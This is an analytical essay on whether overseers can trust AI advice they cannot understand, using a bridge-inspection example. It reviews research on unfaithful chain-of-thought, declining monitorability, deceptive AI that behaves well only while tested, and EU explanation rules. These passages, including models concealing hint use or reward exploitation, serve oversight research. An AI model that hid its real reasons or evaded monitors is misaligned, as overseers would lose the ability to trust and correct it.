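Human professionals also justify decisions after making them. A judge may sense which side should win before finding the legal grounds, and an experienced doctor may recognise an illness before she can say how. People usually judge the verdict or diagnosis by its stated grounds, which they can test even if those grounds were found afterwards. On this view, requiring an AI system to justify its decisions can be useful even if every justification it gives is a rationalisation.

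This reply is entirely convincing for proofs and certificates, which people can check without knowing how the system found them. It also works for some physical claims. If the system reports that the hangers have lost half their thickness, the engineer can send someone to measure them. If they have, she should close the bridge, because the measured loss is a sufficient reason even if the system based its advice on a pattern in the deck.

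The reply is much weaker when a system can choose which facts to mention. Suppose a bridge has 200 sensors, and on a sound bridge each has an independent 5 per cent chance of giving an alarming reading. A sound bridge will then produce about ten alarming readings on average, and the chance of at least three is over 99 per cent. If the system supports its advice with three alarming readings, the engineer can confirm that all three are accurate, but she would find three on almost any sound bridge. She also needs to know how many readings the system chose from and how many alarming ones a sound bridge would normally produce.

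Human professions have some protection against this because reviewers often have similar knowledge to the person who made the decision. Another doctor can order a test the first one left out, and the opposing lawyer can point to evidence that a convenient argument omits. If an AI system has found something no human expert knows, human reviewers may be unable to suggest a rival explanation that fits the same facts. The system may also have learned from thousands of accepted and rejected justifications, which would give it far more practice at satisfying reviewers than one professional gets.

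The county could copy another safeguard from the courts. Lawyers can cite a judge's reason in later cases, so a reason invented to suit one verdict may produce absurd results in another. Similarly, the county could turn the system's stated reason into a rule and apply it to fifty other bridges. If the stated reason for closing a bridge is that its hangers are thin, but the system recommends keeping open other bridges with equally thin hangers and similar traffic, the explanation is at best incomplete. The false explanation of Bob's behaviour would fail in the same way if someone asked the model about a warm day on which he was due to refuse ice cream.

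These tests require comparable cases and enough time to examine them. The engineer can have a hanger measured within a day. But if the claim is that a certain pattern of vibration precedes collapse by about five years, she may need years of records from other bridges to check it. Until she has them, she can only judge how plausible the claim sounds, and the system may have learned to make its claims sound plausible.

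## Whether the reasons models state are the reasons they acted on

Many AI systems write out their reasoning before they answer, in text called a *chain of thought*. If the bridge system did this, the engineer could read this reasoning as well as the explanation it wrote for her. That would help her only if the chain of thought were faithful, meaning that it included the considerations that actually produced the advice. Researchers can't easily observe those considerations inside a model. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) explains that they usually look instead for behaviour that the written reasoning doesn't account for.

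### Planting a hint

Suppose researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question about which planet has the shortest day, and it correctly answers Jupiter. They ask again, adding that a Stanford professor of astronomy believes the answer is Saturn, and the model answers Saturn. The hint is the only change, so it probably caused the new answer. The researchers count the chain of thought as faithful if it gives the professor's opinion as a reason, and as unfaithful if it argues only that Saturn must spin faster because it is less dense, however sensible that argument sounds.

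Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran tests of this kind on 12 models, using 498 questions. With five kinds of written hint, the models switched to the suggested wrong answer 10,276 times in about 30,000 attempts. Only these switches count, because a hint that doesn't change the answer has no influence to report. The chain of thought acknowledged relying on the hint in 7,161 of the switches (69.7 per cent).

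Some of the switches may have had another cause. A model that was unsure between Jupiter and Saturn might have changed its answer no matter what sentence the researchers added. The test would then count its reasoning as unfaithful for omitting an influence that did not exist.

A model can also leave the hint out of its written reasoning and still depend on that reasoning. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that such reasoning can be faithful. It takes cases that fail the hint test, replaces the whole chain of thought with three dots, and checks whether the answer changes. If it does, the written reasoning was contributing to the answer along with the hint. Perhaps the professor's opinion made the model favor Saturn, and the argument about density then decided the answer. The model's account would then be incomplete but not invented, though an engineer would still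 want to know that the professor's opinion had played a part.

### Altering the written reasoning

The three-dots test comes from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The researchers also cut the reasoning short, reworded it and inserted mistakes. In one algebra question, 30 per cent of an imaginary people own a television, and 24 per cent of those owners have at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and correctly chose 7.2 per cent. Its answer depended on this working, because it chose differently when the researchers changed 24 to 20 and let it continue. It calculated 6 per cent, which was not among the choices, and chose 4.67 per cent.

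The chain of thought changed the model's answer less than 10 per cent of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60 per cent of the time on the algebra problems. Without written reasoning, the model could answer 96 per cent of the easiest science questions but only 28 per cent of the algebra problems, so written reasoning could help it more in algebra. That doesn't fully explain the difference between tasks, because on a set of logic questions, writing out the reasoning barely improved accuracy, yet the answers depended on it more than they did on any other task except algebra.

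Larger models produced less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks. Lanham and colleagues found no sign that the wording of the reasoning carried hidden information, since rewording it left accuracy about the same.

These tests show whether a model uses its written reasoning, which is slightly different from whether that reasoning is a true account of how it reached its answer. A model may use every line and still leave out something else that influenced it. If a model settles on an answer before writing its reasoning, it may still describe accurately how it got there.

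### How often models mention hints

In 2023 Turpin and colleagues found that features of a prompt, such as an expert's supposed opinion, could change models' answers without appearing in the chain of thought. A forum post, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, says this rules out the simple picture in which the question determines the reasoning and the reasoning alone determines the answer, but argues that people have made too much of such results.

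Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether models trained to reason at length mention the hints that change their answers. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Models that had learned in training to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

The 12 models Young tested acknowledged hints at rates from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8 per cent, almost twice its earlier figure. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader standard for what counted as acknowledging a hint.

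The results depend heavily on that standard. Young's main figures come from a single AI judge, which decided whether the reasoning showed that the answer depended on the hint. A second method first accepted any reasoning that contained phrases such as "the professor believes", and sent only the rest to a panel of AI judges. It gave an overall rate of 82.6 per cent instead of 69.7. For hints about an expert's opinion, it gave 97.3 per cent instead of 53.9. A statement that a model is "70 per cent faithful" therefore means little unless the reader knows which hints and scoring rule were used.

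The engineer may see only the final answer, which usually discloses less. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of the answers did. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, mentioned hints in 93 per cent of its chains of thought but in none of its answers.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs when nobody plants a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* asked models "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" Models sometimes answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. Answers were unfaithful on 16.3 per cent of question pairs for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 7.0 per cent for ChatGPT-4o and 5.3 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. The engineer could easily test for this by asking whether her bridge is in more danger than a neighbouring one, and then asking the reverse in a new conversation.

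### Tasks that need written reasoning

A model can use a hint as simple as "the professor believes it is Saturn" without writing about it. Written reasoning should be more informative when the model needs it to reach its answer. The research organisation METR tested this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025).

METR chose mathematics problems that its models had failed in all ten attempts, and required whole-number answers to make guessing impractical. It then supplied clues, so a model that now answered correctly had almost certainly used the clue. Some clues took work to decipher. One gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. The phrase has 54 characters, so the answer was 4,056.

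METR examined 21,272 attempts with clues that the models could not use without written reasoning. Only three attempts plausibly left out both the model's steps and any mention of the clue.

This standard is fairly lenient. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", and a model claims it learned in a dream to multiply 8 by 2, then later adds 7. The model passes because its steps are visible, even though it made up the dream. When METR also required models to admit using the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even on complex clues. The engineer might similarly receive a correct calculation with a false account of where its figures came from.

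Even so, a reader may be able to tell that something is wrong. METR gave a second model the reasoning but not the clue, and asked whether the first model had really solved the problem. The second model recognised 99.3 per cent of the attempts that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8 per cent of those that didn't. Even at these rates, most alarms would be false if the problem were rare. If 100 of every 10,000 pieces of advice rested on something undisclosed, such a detector would catch about 99 of them but also flag about 376 honest ones, so only about one alarm in five would be correct.

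An AI system may often need a lot of written reasoning to reach an insight, which is a reason to expect that reasoning to contain useful traces of how it got there. But this applies only when the problem is hard for the system itself. If it can immediately recognise a failing bridge from the sensor readings, the pattern it recognised may never appear in its written reasoning, even if no engineer could have found that pattern in a year. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) extends the idea to languages, proposing that models' stated reasoning is more faithful in languages with less text for them to learn from.

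### How training can weaken the link

*Monitorability* is how well a monitor, usually another AI model, can predict something about a system's behaviour, such as whether it relied on a hint. Reasoning can be unfaithful but monitorable, as in the dream example. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called monitorability a "new and fragile" opportunity for AI safety.

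OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) gave several reasons why models' written reasoning might not stay monitorable. Limits on reasoning length reward models for writing less. Larger models do more computation for each word, so they may work out more without writing it down. Models may also earn high rewards more easily if they avoid reasoning that can lead to poorly rewarded or unwanted results. At the time, however, OpenAI found no material decline in monitorability over two large training runs, and longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. Asking models follow-up questions also made monitoring easier, mainly because of what the models wrote while reasoning about their replies.

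OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reported a substantial decline in how well monitors performed when they read only the chain of thought. They did worse with Astra than with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths of reasoning, mainly because Astra wrote less and often omitted or weakened the evidence they needed. The gap narrowed when Astra reasoned longer, but it did not always close. In one set of health questions, a planted change shifted Astra's answers while its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. Its final answers, though, acknowledged the change more often than Sol's did.

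Astra can also do many more tasks without written reasoning. According to OpenAI, tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the length of the tasks it can do this way, measured by how long they take a person, may have grown about tenfold. METR's result applied to clues that models could not use without writing, so it covers a smaller share of what Astra does.

Six months earlier, OpenAI had found that its models struggled to control what they wrote in their chains of thought, and that further training reduced this ability. Astra's ability to do this grew during training. OpenAI is still investigating the cause, but is fairly confident that it did not directly reward or penalise the content of the reasoning. OpenAI had earlier graded models' written reasoning during training by mistake, and presented evidence that this had not damaged monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review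 of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agreed with that analysis.

Future designs could make even less of a model's reasoning readable. Astra uses a looped design, which passes data through the same layers repeatedly. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were concerned less about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until people could see none of a model's reasoning steps. OpenAI says it is working on alternatives to reading the chain of thought, including methods that examine a model's activations.

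### Reading a model's internal states

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes one such method, the *Jacobian lens*. The lens estimates how a small change in the activations at one layer would affect the chance that the model produces each word, then or later in the text. The researchers average this effect over a thousand sample texts. They can then take the activations at any moment and rank the words the model is poised to produce, whether or not it produces them.

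When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five, for example, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", words that appeared in neither the request nor the reply. It also showed the model detecting a bug in code and identifying what a protein does from its sequence. In a model they knew was disposed to write malicious code, the lens showed the words "secretly" and "trick".

Researchers can also use the lens to test whether a concept affects the output, by exchanging it for another in the activations and seeing what changes. Suppose the bridge system's stated reason is a problem with the hangers, but "deck" ranks highly in the lens output and "hangers" does not appear. If exchanging "deck" for another part of the bridge changes the advice, the stated reason is probably a rationalisation. This evidence would not depend on the system's own account.

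For now, the lens gives an approximate and incomplete picture. The basic version handles only concepts that match a single item in the model's vocabulary, usually a word or part of one, though extensions can handle some phrases. Its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network. The lens also misses most of what the network represents, and a model can still write fluently and draw many simple inferences when researchers suppress the part the lens does read. The deck could therefore have played a role even if "deck" did not appear in the output.

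Even if the list of words is accurate, the engineer can't tell from "deck, vibration, frost" how the three are connected. The lens is also limited to the model's existing vocabulary. If an insight depends on a concept that has no word, of the kind Hewitt and colleagues want to name, the lens can at best show a few related words.

### Faithful reasoning that nobody can follow

Some models write reasoning that appears to work but makes little sense to people. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* examined 14 models. Several, including DeepSeek-R1, often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters into their reasoning before giving a coherent answer. Claude models' reasoning was easier to read.

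The illegible parts of the models' reasoning seemed to be useful, because accuracy fell heavily when the study gave models only the legible parts. Legibility also fell on harder questions, where an overseer would most need it. But when a model answered the same question many times, its less legible attempts were no more accurate. The illegible text might therefore be a meaningless by-product of training, and removing it might hurt accuracy partly because it leaves gaps in the reasoning.

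How a hosting company ran the model may also explain some of the effect. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* repeated the DeepSeek-R1 experiments with a different host, and the average illegibility score fell from 4.30 to 2.30. No response scored above 5, whereas 29.4 per cent had scored above 7 in the original experiments.

An overseer can fail to learn a system's reasons because the system's report of them is untrue, or because it is true but too long or too strange to follow. Faithfulness tests check only whether the report is true. An accurate printout of the several million small interactions behind the bridge advice would pass the hint tests because it would conceal nothing, but the engineer still could not follow it.

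Other researchers measure whether a reader can follow the reasoning. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, score this *legibility* separately from *coverage*, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. Leading models scored well on both, even on difficult problems. However, a language model assigned the scores, and in the circuit experiment by Ai and colleagues, language-model graders predicted poorly what people would learn. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, study whether weaker models can use a stronger model's reasoning. This is closer to the engineer's position, but the readers are still machines.

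A second system could summarize the millions of interactions in two pages that the engineer can read. She would then have to check whether the summary was faithful, and to do that she would have to repeat the hint tests on the second system.

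## When advice may be trusted without being understood

The county engineer already relies on many things she has never checked. She takes the strength of the steel from the mill's test report and the theory of metal fatigue from textbooks. Philosophers call learning from what other people say *testimony*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* asks why a hearer should take a speaker's word when speakers can lie, make mistakes or express themselves badly. Good answers for human experts might also apply to an AI system whose reasoning nobody can follow.

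### Results that no one person can check

Hardwig (1985) argues in *Epistemic Dependence* that a person can have good reasons to believe something without having any evidence for it herself, if she has good reasons to think somebody else has the evidence.

His main example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. Five groups then searched more than two million photographs and found 47 events of the kind they wanted. One group spent some 60 person-years analysing about a third of the data. Many of the authors would not know how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper. None of them could have revised the underlying theory in light of the result, and most theorists could not have run the experiment.

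Hardwig concludes that either people can know things "vicariously", or the community knows them and no individual does. He thinks a person who refused to rely on experts would have cruder and less reliable beliefs.

But he also holds that a chain of trust must end with someone who has the evidence. The physics team's chain ends with the people who took the measurements, and they can explain what they did. In the bridge case, the council trusts the engineer and the engineer trusts a machine. The machine may have excellent evidence, but no human can examine how it used that evidence.

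Hardwig accepts that a layperson may refuse to defer to an expert who seems biased, dishonest or protective of colleagues. He thinks such faults matter less among experts, because their peers will catch them. An AI system that outclasses every human has no human peers to catch its faults.

### Letting an authority's belief replace one's own reasons

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski defends a stronger form of deference in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). Suppose a person conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing what an authority believes than by working it out herself. Zagzebski argues that the authority's belief should then replace her own reasons, not just be weighed alongside them.

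Deferring to the AI system is appealing when it is more accurate than the engineer. Suppose it is right about 95 per cent of bridges and she is right about 70 per cent. She will be right 95 per cent of the time if she always defers, but only 70 per cent of the time if she overrules the system whenever they disagree.

The engineer's own opinion is still useful. The system will be right and the engineer wrong on 28.5 per cent of bridges, and the reverse will be true on 3.5 per cent, so the system is right in 89 per cent of their disagreements. When they disagree, she should still accept its answer, but the chance that it is wrong has risen from 5 to 11 per cent, which might justify an extra inspection.

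Her own reasons also let her reject absurd advice. If the system recommends closing a bridge that the county demolished last year, she should conclude that the system has malfunctioned.

### Goldman's tests when the expert is a machine

Hardwig later described a layperson's trust in experts as blind. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) replies that a novice can have good reasons to trust one expert over another without sharing either expert's reasons. He lists five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, ratings and credentials, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

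Novices can assess some parts of an expert's argument. Goldman calls a statement *exoteric* if it lies outside the expert's field, so that a novice may be able to check it, and *esoteric* if only an expert could check it. The engineer can check whether forty-tonne lorries still use the road, even if she cannot assess the system's theory of how the hangers fail. Goldman adds that an expert who rebuts every objection, while her opponent rebuts none, probably knows more. He warns that quick, smooth replies are a poor sign of knowledge because coached speakers can produce them. They are a worse sign in AI systems, which can reply instantly and fluently even when they are wrong.

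Agreement from other experts means little if they all copied the same source. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers accept whatever he believes, so a thousand of them agreeing with him adds nothing to his credibility. Agreement among several copies of one AI system is weak evidence for much the same reason, and so may be agreement among systems from different companies, which may share training data and methods.

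Suppose three systems each misjudge 10 per cent of bridges. If their mistakes are independent, all three will misjudge only one bridge in a thousand. But if a flaw in their shared training makes them all misjudge the same 5 per cent of bridges, and their other mistakes are independent, all three will be wrong about roughly 5 per cent of bridges. Adding a hundred more systems with the same flaw will not bring that below 5 per cent.

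In *When experts disagree*, Coady disputes Goldman's principle that agreement adds nothing unless it is independent. In this example, agreement between partly dependent systems still cuts the chance of error from 10 to 5 per cent, though this is a much smaller reduction than three opinions might seem to provide.

Credentials have a different weakness, because they are limited by what the examiners know. Goldman treats them as a kind of agreement, since established experts certify trainees who have mastered what the field considers fundamental. Human examiners can test whether an AI system knows what engineers know, but they cannot mark its superhuman insights, because those go beyond what any engineer knows.

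The engineer can still look for interests that might bias the advice. She can ask whether the system's maker also sells bridge repairs, or whether the maker trained the system on engineers' approval. These questions would not reveal any aims the system acquired in training that its maker did not intend.

Goldman also compares the novice to a juror who hears conflicting eyewitnesses. The juror can find out whether each witness was at the scene and has good eyesight. Similarly, the engineer can check whether the strain sensors were connected and calibrated when the system took its readings. She can do this even if the system far outclasses her, because she is checking its information, not its reasoning. If the sensors were faulty, she has a good reason to reject the advice, but even if they worked, the system may have misinterpreted the readings.

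That leaves track records, which an overseer can use without following any of the reasoning.

### Drugs that worked before anyone knew why

The best-known argument for relying on records comes from medicine. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues that doctors should not sacrifice accuracy for explanations, because medical knowledge of causes is often incomplete. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but nobody worked out how it relieves pain until 1971. People have taken the diabetes drug metformin for over 70 years, and Carter notes that scientists still do not fully understand how it works.

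A convincing explanation can also do harm. In the 1980s doctors gave certain drugs to heart attack survivors because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which were associated with sudden death. The reasoning was clear and plausible. In 1989 a large trial found that patients who took the drugs died more often than those who took a placebo.

But people had evidence that metformin worked even though they could not explain how. Carter describes how the drug emerged from herbal medicine, chemical purification, animal studies and clinical trials. The economist Filipe Campante says that people may not need to understand an AI discovery that works, but they do need experts who can test whether it works. The medical cases therefore support trusting advice that people have tested, but not trusting untested advice just because the AI system giving it is impressive.

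The test also has to match how people will use the advice. In the 1990s researchers trained several programs to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. One program learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk. This was true in the hospital records, because doctors had given those patients intensive care. A hospital that used the prediction to send asthma patients home would have endangered them. The researchers noticed the problem because they could read that program's rules. A neural network could have learned the same pattern without anyone seeing it, and testing its accuracy on past records would not have revealed the problem.

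A trial in which doctors followed the program's advice could have revealed the mistake, but some patients might have died first. Understanding the advice can therefore save lives even when a trial would eventually show whether it was right.

### How long a clean record must be

A system with no recorded failures may still fail sometimes. Suppose it fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5 per cent:

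(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

The 95 per cent upper bound on a failure rate is the rate above which a clean record of a given length would occur less than 5 per cent of the time. For example, if 3,000 people take a drug and none has a particular side effect, the drug might still cause it in about 1 person in 1,000.

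Bounding the failure rate at 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. If the county checked the system's advice by taking apart one bridge a week, the trials would take nearly 600 years. If one trial failed, the county would need about 47,000 in total to reach the same bound.

The engineer may not need such a low bound, depending on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a collapse would be 50 times as bad as closing a sound bridge. She should then close the bridge if the chance of collapse is more than 1 in 51, or about 2 per cent. She could reasonably follow advice to close it even if she had serious doubts about the system.

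Advice to keep a bridge open needs much stronger support than advice to close one. When the engineer thinks a bridge is dangerous and the system disagrees, she should follow the system only if the chance of collapse is below 2 per cent. To establish that from the record alone, she would need about 150 comparable cases in which the system had advised keeping a bridge open and had been right every time. The forty closures in the system's record would not help, because they show how often it raises false alarms, not how often it misses a dangerous bridge.

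### When a good record misleads

The 3/n rule gives an average over cases like the ones tested, and a particular bridge may be unlike them. Suppose one bridge in 20,000 has an unusual type of joint, and the system is always wrong about those bridges but right about all others. Its overall failure rate is 1 in 20,000. Thirty thousand randomly chosen trials would have a 22 per cent chance of including no such bridge. The county could correctly report a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, even though an engineer whose bridge had the joint would be certain to get bad advice.

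Trials can also be less independent than they look. If 30,000 successful predictions all concern the same ten bridges, they may provide little more evidence than ten successful trials, which are consistent with a failure rate as high as about 26 per cent.

Some decisions have no earlier cases to count. A government that rebuilds its national power grid to an AI system's design will do so once. It could look at the system's record on smaller grids, but someone would have to judge whether success on those is good evidence about the national one. That judgment requires some understanding of why the smaller designs worked.

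Conditions change too. Lorries get heavier, winters get colder, and the system's maker may replace the model. A new model starts with no record of its own, though its similarity to the old one may justify some confidence.

A system's success can also erode the skills of the people who keep its record. Park (2026), in *Automation Without Understanding*, worries about systems that are right often enough to become indispensable. He argues that when such a system makes a serious recommendation, someone must be able to ask what it optimised, what evidence it left out and how it might still fail. If the county stops training bridge inspectors after the system has performed well for ten years, it may have nobody left who can recognise a later mistake.

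A track record is least reliable when an adviser behaves differently once the stakes are high. An AI system might do this because, unlike a drug in a clinical trial, it might be able to tell when it is being tested. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that some dangerous behaviour may first appear when a system can actually succeed at it. Until then, a system that understood its situation could choose outputs that made it look trustworthy.

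Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that her system is of this kind. If such a system would pass every low-stakes test, 30,000 passes should leave her estimate at 10 per cent, because an honest system would pass them too. But if the deceptive system would mistake one test in 10,000 for a real opportunity and give itself away, it would have only about a 5 per cent chance of passing all 30,000. A clean record would then reduce her estimate to about 0.6 per cent. Tests are therefore much more informative if the system cannot reliably distinguish them from real decisions.

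In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano accepts that AI systems may deliberately take power from humans, but argues that researchers can learn about such behaviour in advance by studying deception before it becomes catastrophic. He also expects developers to keep training systems as their abilities gradually increase, which would avoid a sudden jump from safe tests to dangerous uses. Evidence from earlier systems would then be more relevant, though someone would still have to judge whether the next system was similar enough to the last.

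### Whether checking is easier than finding

If the record is not enough, the engineer could try to check the advice itself. Yudkowsky thinks this would fail for the most important plans, which are plans for what he calls a *pivotal act*, a single action decisive enough to stop anyone else from building an AI system that destroys the world. If people cannot already carry out such an act, an AI system's plan for one must depend on knowledge that people lack, so they could not work out all the plan's consequences. Yudkowsky concludes that no plan is both powerful enough to save the world and simple enough for people to check before they use it.

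His standard is demanding, since nobody can foresee *all* the consequences of closing a bridge either. But the engineer can foresee roughly the worst that closing it could do, whatever the system's reasons. The argument is stronger when a plan has many unfamiliar steps and the system may have hidden something harmful in one of them, as it could if it sent her the design for a new kind of bridge.

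Christiano calls Yudkowsky's claim "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". In his experience, checking an idea is much easier than producing it in almost every field of research and development. He also doubts that anyone needs a pivotal act, because AI systems could reduce the danger through many smaller contributions, such as better safety research and convincing demonstrations of the risks. People might be able to check each of these contributions.

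An answer can be much easier to check than to find. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei points out that a sudoku takes a long time to solve but moments to check, and that anyone can quickly try out a website that took a team of engineers many years to build. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* applies the same principle to research on making AI systems safe. The Riemann proof, which took weeks to find and minutes to check, is an even more striking case.

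NP is a class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems cannot be solved quickly, which would make checking a solution to them easier than finding one. But NP includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so this does not show that checking is easy for other problems.

Producing something is sometimes easier than checking it. A computer can multiply two 300-digit prime numbers in an instant, but there is no known practical way to confirm from the product alone that it has exactly two prime factors. If the person who made the number also supplies the factors, checking is easy. How hard it is to check an AI system's work may therefore depend on what evidence the system can supply and whether it does.

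In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), John Wentworth, who also researches AI safety, objects to Christiano's view. He believes that if he researched almost anything in his house in depth, such as his keyboard, refrigerator or carpet, he would find flaws that made his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to avoid. He didn't notice them when he bought the goods because he didn't know what to look for, so manufacturers had little reason to fix them. Wentworth expects the same to happen when people delegate safety research to AI systems, because people don't know which properties of the work matter most.

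One commenter replied that when he learns more about popular products, he mostly discovers clever features he had not appreciated. Shoppers have limited time, and a product can be well worth buying even if an expert could improve it. This is a good answer for refrigerators but a weaker one for a bridge design, where one overlooked flaw could kill people.

The discussion beneath the essay also describes a case in which hindsight fails. A hundred workers each make one part of an expensive product, which works only if every part does. The company can launch it only once, and the launch fails. One worker, who built a backup connector, may never find out whether it was at fault, because isolating the cause would itself be a large and costly project.

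Even experts who know what to look for can miss a flaw. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before one of them found the mistake. Kempe's mistake was accidental, and a system that was trying to deceive reviewers could put its mistake where they were least likely to look.

Christiano's comparison may be correct and still not help the engineer. If she would need a thousand years to discover the weakness in her bridge and ten years to check the system's account of it, checking is a hundred times easier than finding, but she can't finish checking in the month she has.

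Extra time would help the engineer only with the questions she thought to ask. No list specifies everything a bridge must withstand in the way that a theorem's formal statement specifies what a proof must show. If the new design has a weakness that no earlier bridge had, she may check every item on her list and still approve the design.

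## What explanation rules demand, and the alternatives

Lawmakers and AI companies have already had to decide how much people must know before they rely on an AI system. Some European Union (EU) rules entitle people to an explanation of decisions that affect them, and another specifies what overseers must be able to do. AI companies have begun to write formal arguments that their systems are safe.

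### A refused phone contract

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment had rated her a poor risk. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which produced the assessment, told her it had weighted certain facts about her equally. An Austrian court saw clear signs that this account was false, because the score the firm had sent her indicated very good credit standing.

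The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a decision based solely on automated processing. In case C-203/22 (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that this requires an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data. Dun & Bradstreet had to explain any difference between its real result and the one it had sent the customer.

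The ruling therefore requires faithful reasons that are also concise and easy to understand. A company cannot just send a complex formula or describe every step of the calculation, and it cannot use its system's complexity as a reason to refuse. The Court's main aim was to let people contest decisions, which they cannot do effectively without understanding the reasons.

If a decision depends on millions of small interactions, a company may be unable to give an account that is both concise and true. As a partial solution, the Court suggested telling the customer how far a change in her data would have changed the result. For example, the company might say that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one. If the record had her moving date wrong, she could then correct it. A regulator could also test the company's statement by rerunning the program with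 a different date, which makes the statement harder to fake than most explanations.

Statements about what would have changed a decision are less useful when no single change would have been enough. If the assessment used thirty yes/no facts, there are 142,506 ways to change five of them at once. A computer could try them all, but a customer would learn little from a list of the thousands that reversed the decision. Such statements also don't explain why the facts matter. Suzuki and Wang recommend designing AI rules on the assumption that explanations will never be completely faithful, which is compatible with the Court's approach.

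The Court of Justice of the European Union has ruled that a company claiming an explanation would reveal trade secrets must give the protected information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see (*Automated credit assessment*, press summary, 2025). The customer may therefore have to trust someone else to check whether the explanation is true.

### Articles 86 and 14 of the AI Act

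The EU's AI Act separately gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that seriously affect them. *Article 86*, in the European Commission's official online text, entitles them to a clear account of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's "main elements". The organisation that used the system must give this account, so it has to disclose the main factors in its own decision but not how the system reached its output. A bank could perhaps comply by saying that it relied on an AI credit score and the applicant's income, without explaining the score.

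Article 86 does not mention contesting a decision. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively. That would require more detail than a list of factors usually gives.

Article 86 covers only some of the systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to *What are the rights provided by the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm Steptoe, it excludes safety components used in managing road traffic or supplying electricity. If the county were in the EU and the bridge system counted as a road traffic safety component, motorists would have no right under Article 86 to an explanation of the closure. They would have no such right under the GDPR either, since the engineer makes the final decision and the system uses no personal data.

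The European Commission's *Article 14* concerns overseers. A high-risk system must allow them, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware that people tend to rely on AI output too much
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or reverse the output
- stop the system safely.

An overseer could have all these abilities without knowing the reasons for any particular output. The engineer could know that the system performs badly in hard frost and overrule it on frosty days, yet not know why it recommends closing her bridge. Article 14 therefore requires neither faithful reasons nor the main factors behind an output. It lets the overseer reject advice, but she may not know when she should. *Automation bias in the AI Act* adds that over-reliance also comes from a system's design and the setting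 in which people use it, and that the Act doesn't adequately address these causes because it focuses on the companies providing the systems.

In July 2026 the EU postponed many of these duties. Under the amending regulation, Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems in products covered by other EU safety laws. Systems already on the market on those dates are exempt unless their designs later change significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

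It is less clear when people can use the right in Article 86. Under the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, most of the Act, including Article 86, has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that define high-risk systems are an exception, so people may be unable to use the right until December 2027.

### Safety cases and statements of understanding

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to safety-critical industries.

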